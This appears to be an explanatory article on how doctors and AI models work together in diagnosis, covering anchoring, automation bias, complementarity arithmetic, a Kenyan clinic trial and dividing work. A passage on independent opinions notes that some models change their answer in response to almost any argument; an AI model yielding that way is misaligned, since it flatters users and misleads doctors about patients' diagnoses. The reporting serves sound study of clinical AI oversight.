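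Two other measures reduced the harm from misleading advice. One was to add a statement that the doctor was not confident in their reasoning. In the three models tested, this restored most or all of the lost accuracy in including the correct diagnosis and kept the benefit of expert advice. The other was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions they repeated from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful ones.

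### Keeping the two opinions independent

Neither workflow in the trial kept the doctor's and the model's answers independent. Doctors in the AI-first workflow saw the model's answer before forming their own, and in the AI-second workflow the model received the doctor's. To keep both answers independent, the software would have to withhold each one until the other was complete. It could send the case to the model in one session while the doctor wrote an answer in a separate form.

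The comparison would then happen in a new session. Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring remains a risk whenever a model combines human and machine opinions, so the software should keep both original answers on the screen beside the synthesis. The doctor could check whether the synthesis had left out a diagnosis or understated a disagreement. In the discussion that follows, the doctor should not take the model's agreement as confirmation, since some models change their answer in response to almost any argument.

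Doctors take longer when they first write an answer independently. AI-second cases took 92 seconds longer than AI-first cases once the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. Doctors might also become attached to what they had written, a tendency that worried Rodman in 2024. The trial is mildly reassuring on this point, because all fourteen AI-second doctors who never discussed a case with the model still changed something after reading its analysis.

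The case description poses a harder problem. Hospital cases do not come with a ready-made vignette, so the doctor usually writes the summary. A doctor who suspects narrowed leg arteries may describe the calf pain in detail and leave out the recent angioplasty. The summary would then steer the model toward the doctor's diagnosis without stating it. To avoid this, the software would need to draw on the underlying record, including the nurses' notes, test results and earlier visits, as well as the doctor's summary.

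## Whether a doctor and an AI together can outperform either alone

Doctors who used the custom GPT-4 in the trial by Everett and colleagues did not outscore GPT-4 by itself. In the earlier management trial, doctors with GPT-4 also scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. If medical practice were like these tests, a better design could bring doctors up to the model's level, but they would not improve on its performance.

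### Augmentation and complementarity

A doctor and an AI achieve augmentation when the doctor does better with the AI than without it, and complementarity when they also do better than the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines complementarity as the team making less error than either the human or the AI alone on the same task and cases.

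In 2009 Charles Friedman, an informatics researcher, proposed that "a person working in partnership with an information resource" is "better" than "that same person unassisted". He called this the "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics, and it is the best-known statement of what computers should do for doctors. It has no mathematical proof and works more as a goal for the field. It compares the assisted person only with the unassisted one, not with the resource alone. That hardly mattered when the resource was a textbook, because a textbook can't make a diagnosis.

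Suppose, as a made-up example, that a doctor alone diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly and an AI alone diagnoses 85. If the AI is right in every case the doctor gets right, choosing between their answers can never produce more than 85 correct diagnoses. Now suppose the AI misses some cases the doctor gets right, so that both are right in 60 cases, only the doctor in 10, only the AI in 25, and neither in 5. Their combined result then depends on whose answer the doctor chooses in the 35 cases where only one of them is right.

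| How the doctor settles the 35 cases | Correct out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 70 | No gain |
| Picks the right answer 20 times | 80 | Augmentation only |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 85 | Augmentation only |
| Picks the right answer 30 times | 90 | Complementarity |
| Always picks the right answer | 95 | Complementarity |

To beat the AI, the doctor has to overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. A doctor who rightly overrules it in 8 of the 10 cases, but wrongly overrules it in 10 of the 25, ends up with 83 correct diagnoses, two fewer than the AI alone.

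A stronger model makes it harder for the doctor and AI together to outperform the AI alone. If the AI misses only three cases that the doctor would have got right, the doctor could cancel out any possible gain by wrongly overruling the AI three times. This arithmetic leaves out the possibility that the two might together reach a diagnosis neither had proposed.

### Average results across experiments

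In experiments, AI commonly improves people's performance (augmentation), but it is uncommon for a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two alone (complementarity). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI from all fields, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

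Part of that shortfall may be a statistical artifact, because taking the higher of two noisy scores makes the benchmark slightly too high. But the same researchers had found a shortfall of 0.23 in 2024, in an almost entirely different set of studies that mostly used older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations in that earlier set gained 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better alone and lost 0.54 when the AI was. GPT-4 outscored the doctors on the six vignettes, so those trials resemble the cases where combinations usually lose.

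The medical results are similar but less certain. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025) combined 15 studies with 498 doctors and found that LLMs improved their accuracy by a small amount, 0.20 standard deviations (interval 0.12 to 0.29). *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could combine only two studies that scored diagnosis and management together. The average gain was 4.9 percentage points, but the prediction interval, the estimated range for the effect in a new setting, ran from −32 to 41. In studies that included the AI alone, doctors with AI did not consistently beat it.

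### What doctors know that a model does not

The case for expecting doctors and AI to complement each other rests on three claims: doctors know things the model does not, they can recognize its errors, and a good design lets them use both. Vignettes barely test the first claim, because they give the doctor and the model the same text. With a real patient, the doctor can see how ill the person looks, notice a hesitant answer and ask another question.

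Even on written cases, doctors and models seem to make different mistakes. In the Pakistani trial, the LLM scored higher overall, but doctors outperformed it in some cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* provides stronger evidence. It analyzed more than 2,000 written cases and found that groups mixing doctors and LLMs beat individual doctors, individual LLMs, and groups made up of only doctors or only LLMs. Adding doctors could not have improved on a group of LLMs if the doctors had made the same errors. This shows that doctors and LLMs complement each other when many opinions are combined, but a doctor with one chatbot still has to decide which of two opinions to trust.

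Doctors may also have an advantage when talking with patients. Google DeepMind has tested an "AI co-clinician" in simulated telemedicine, and The Decoder reports that it still performs worse than experienced doctors.

But models also do well with the messier information of a real emergency department. In a 2026 study in Science, Brodeur and colleagues compared a model with doctors at successive points in real emergency visits. Brodeur said in Digital Health Insights that the model performed "quite well" both at triage and at the end of the visit, and that its results and the doctors' converged as more information came in. So a shortage of information did not by itself give the doctors an advantage. The comparison does not show what a doctor at the bedside could have added to the model's analysis.

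### Doctors with GPT-5.4

A randomized study from April 2026 tested whether doctors use what a strong model offers. It appears in an expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the harm LLMs' medical recommendations could cause. Rodman, Jonathan Chen and Ethan Goh are the paper's senior authors.

The 101 participants were fully trained generalists, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. The researchers based the 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each participant wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including other AI tools. This produced 202 plans per condition. An automated grader checked the plans against actions that specialists had rated as appropriate or harmful, giving the most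 weight to errors that could do severe harm.

Doctors scored higher under both AI conditions than with conventional resources, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001 for each). Wu and colleagues nevertheless call the gains relatively minor compared with the gap between unassisted doctors and the best models. Many participants hardly used the AI. They sent GPT-5.4 at least one message in only 222 of the 404 cases where it was available, although some consulted other AI tools instead. When they did write to GPT-5.4, they sent 1.8 messages on average.

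The chat transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans. Rodman had seen something similar in the 2024 logs, but here the researchers could compare each omission with the specialists' ratings. They also calculated scores for hypothetical plans that added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave the doctors to the doctors' own plans. These scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers in the same chats.

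Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors and AI have complementary strengths that are not yet being fully used. The result is weaker than it may seem, because the doctors' questions had shaped GPT-5.4's answers, and those answers are easier to beat than the ones the model gives when it has a full case and a carefully written prompt. Adding every suggestion also makes the plan longer, with more tests and appointments, and the specialists' ratings did not account for their cost.

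### Accepting the model's errors

Doctors who ignore good advice from AI lose part of its benefit. The opposite danger is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output, including its errors, without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial with deliberate errors in the AI's advice for half the cases, shows how much this can reduce diagnostic accuracy. Doctors offered the flawed advice got the top diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those offered unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

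That figure is an average over all six vignettes. If the harm was confined to the three with planted errors, it was about twice as large in those three. Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Explanations do not reliably prevent these errors either. *AI Consilium*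 (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Teaching doctors to heed the model could make automation bias worse, even while raising their average score. In the made-up example, suppose the doctor accepts the AI's answer in 60% of the 35 cases, regardless of who is right. The doctor then gets 79 cases right and catches four of the AI's ten correctable errors. If a course raises acceptance to 80%, the total rises to 82, but the doctor catches only two of those errors. To score above the AI's own 85, the doctor needs better judgment about when to defer, because deferring more often regardless of who is right can never raise the total past 85.

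No trial described here measures which effect a course has in practice. The doctors in the planted-error trial had all learned to evaluate AI output critically, so training does not make doctors immune to AI errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped or hurt.

### Loss of skill

Doctors who regularly rely on AI may also become worse at diagnosing without it. In the made-up example, if long reliance cut the cases that only the doctor gets right from ten to five, the best possible result for the pair would fall from 95 to 90. The doctor might not notice, because the AI would still be right in most cases.

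Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain how to measure whether repeated use of an AI tool changes doctors' decisions. Researchers would give some doctors the tool for a period, take it away, and compare their decisions with those of doctors who had never had it. They would also compare long-term users with first-time users to see whether experience with the tool makes doctors more or less careful with it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use. The vignette trials could not have detected such changes because most gave the doctors about an hour.

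### Patients in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Better scores matter only if they lead to better care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in Nature Medicine, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI tool leads to better care. They ran a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a GPT-4o tool built into the medical record and 51 to work without it.

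The design avoided some of the problems in the 2024 trial. The tool read the notes as the clinical officer typed them, so nobody had to write a prompt. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer could ignore its advice. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations gave higher ratings to the notes of officers who had the tool. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high as in the control group (interval 1.25 to 2.34), and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. These ratings may overstate the change in care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in starting treatment for high blood pressure.

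The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But the two groups had very different shares of patients from some clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (interval 0.55 to 1.08). Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but anything from 13 fewer to one more is plausible. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

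The trial also shows how the officers handled disagreement. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified. That must include some cases where officers partly followed the advice, since the other cases make up only 42.7% of the total. In these clinics, ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. The trial had no AI-only group, so it tested augmentation but could not test complementarity.

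### Rodman's view of the doctor's role

The "doctor extender" that Rodman described in 2024 leaves the decision with a doctor who sees the patient. His work at Google DeepMind on overseeing AI that deals directly with patients implies that the doctor would supervise the AI instead.

In the NOHARM paper, which Rodman helped draft, Wu and colleagues similarly expect health systems to move from having doctors review every AI output to having them audit the system as a whole, because checking every case is "neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable". They still leave the final judgment to clinicians, and regard blindly following a model's plan as a human error. This is a demanding role, given the evidence on automation bias, and they warn that errors become harder to detect as models improve.

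The paper also calls for urgent studies of doctors and AI working together under realistic conditions. Brodeur argues for the same kind of study, based on the emergency department results. He told Digital Health Insights that models are now so capable that "it's time to put them into the hands of a physician" and see whether decisions improve.

### Dividing the work

Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, have argued for dividing tasks between doctors and AI instead of having both work on everything. The evidence on combinations gives this view some support. If the AI is better at some kind of case, a doctor who reviews its answers may introduce more errors than they correct. Letting the AI handle those cases would avoid that loss of accuracy and free the doctor's time for other patients. An article summarized by epocrates, a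 medical reference service, makes a similar argument but with an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people and AI divided the labor, combinations did better compared with both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. They treat this as a hypothesis because the experiments that divided the labor also differed in other ways.

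Dividing cases between doctors and AI is difficult because someone has to assign each patient before anyone knows the diagnosis. The man with cholesterol embolism could have looked like a routine case of narrowed leg arteries. If an AI worked alone, nobody would be there to notice what it left out. Among the 28 models in the NOHARM tests, the worst gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

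Another AI model can also check for such errors. When Wu and colleagues had models review plans, scores averaged 2.6 percentage points higher if a model reviewed another model's plan rather than its own. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. But a second model that reads the same text cannot supply facts that nobody recorded.

A doctor and an AI can also divide the work within a case. The doctor could question and examine the patient while the AI searched the record for findings that the leading diagnosis does not explain. This would use the doctor's access to the patient and the AI's thoroughness, and it is compatible with Rodman's idea of a second opinion. The doctor would still have to decide what to do when a finding pointed to a different diagnosis.
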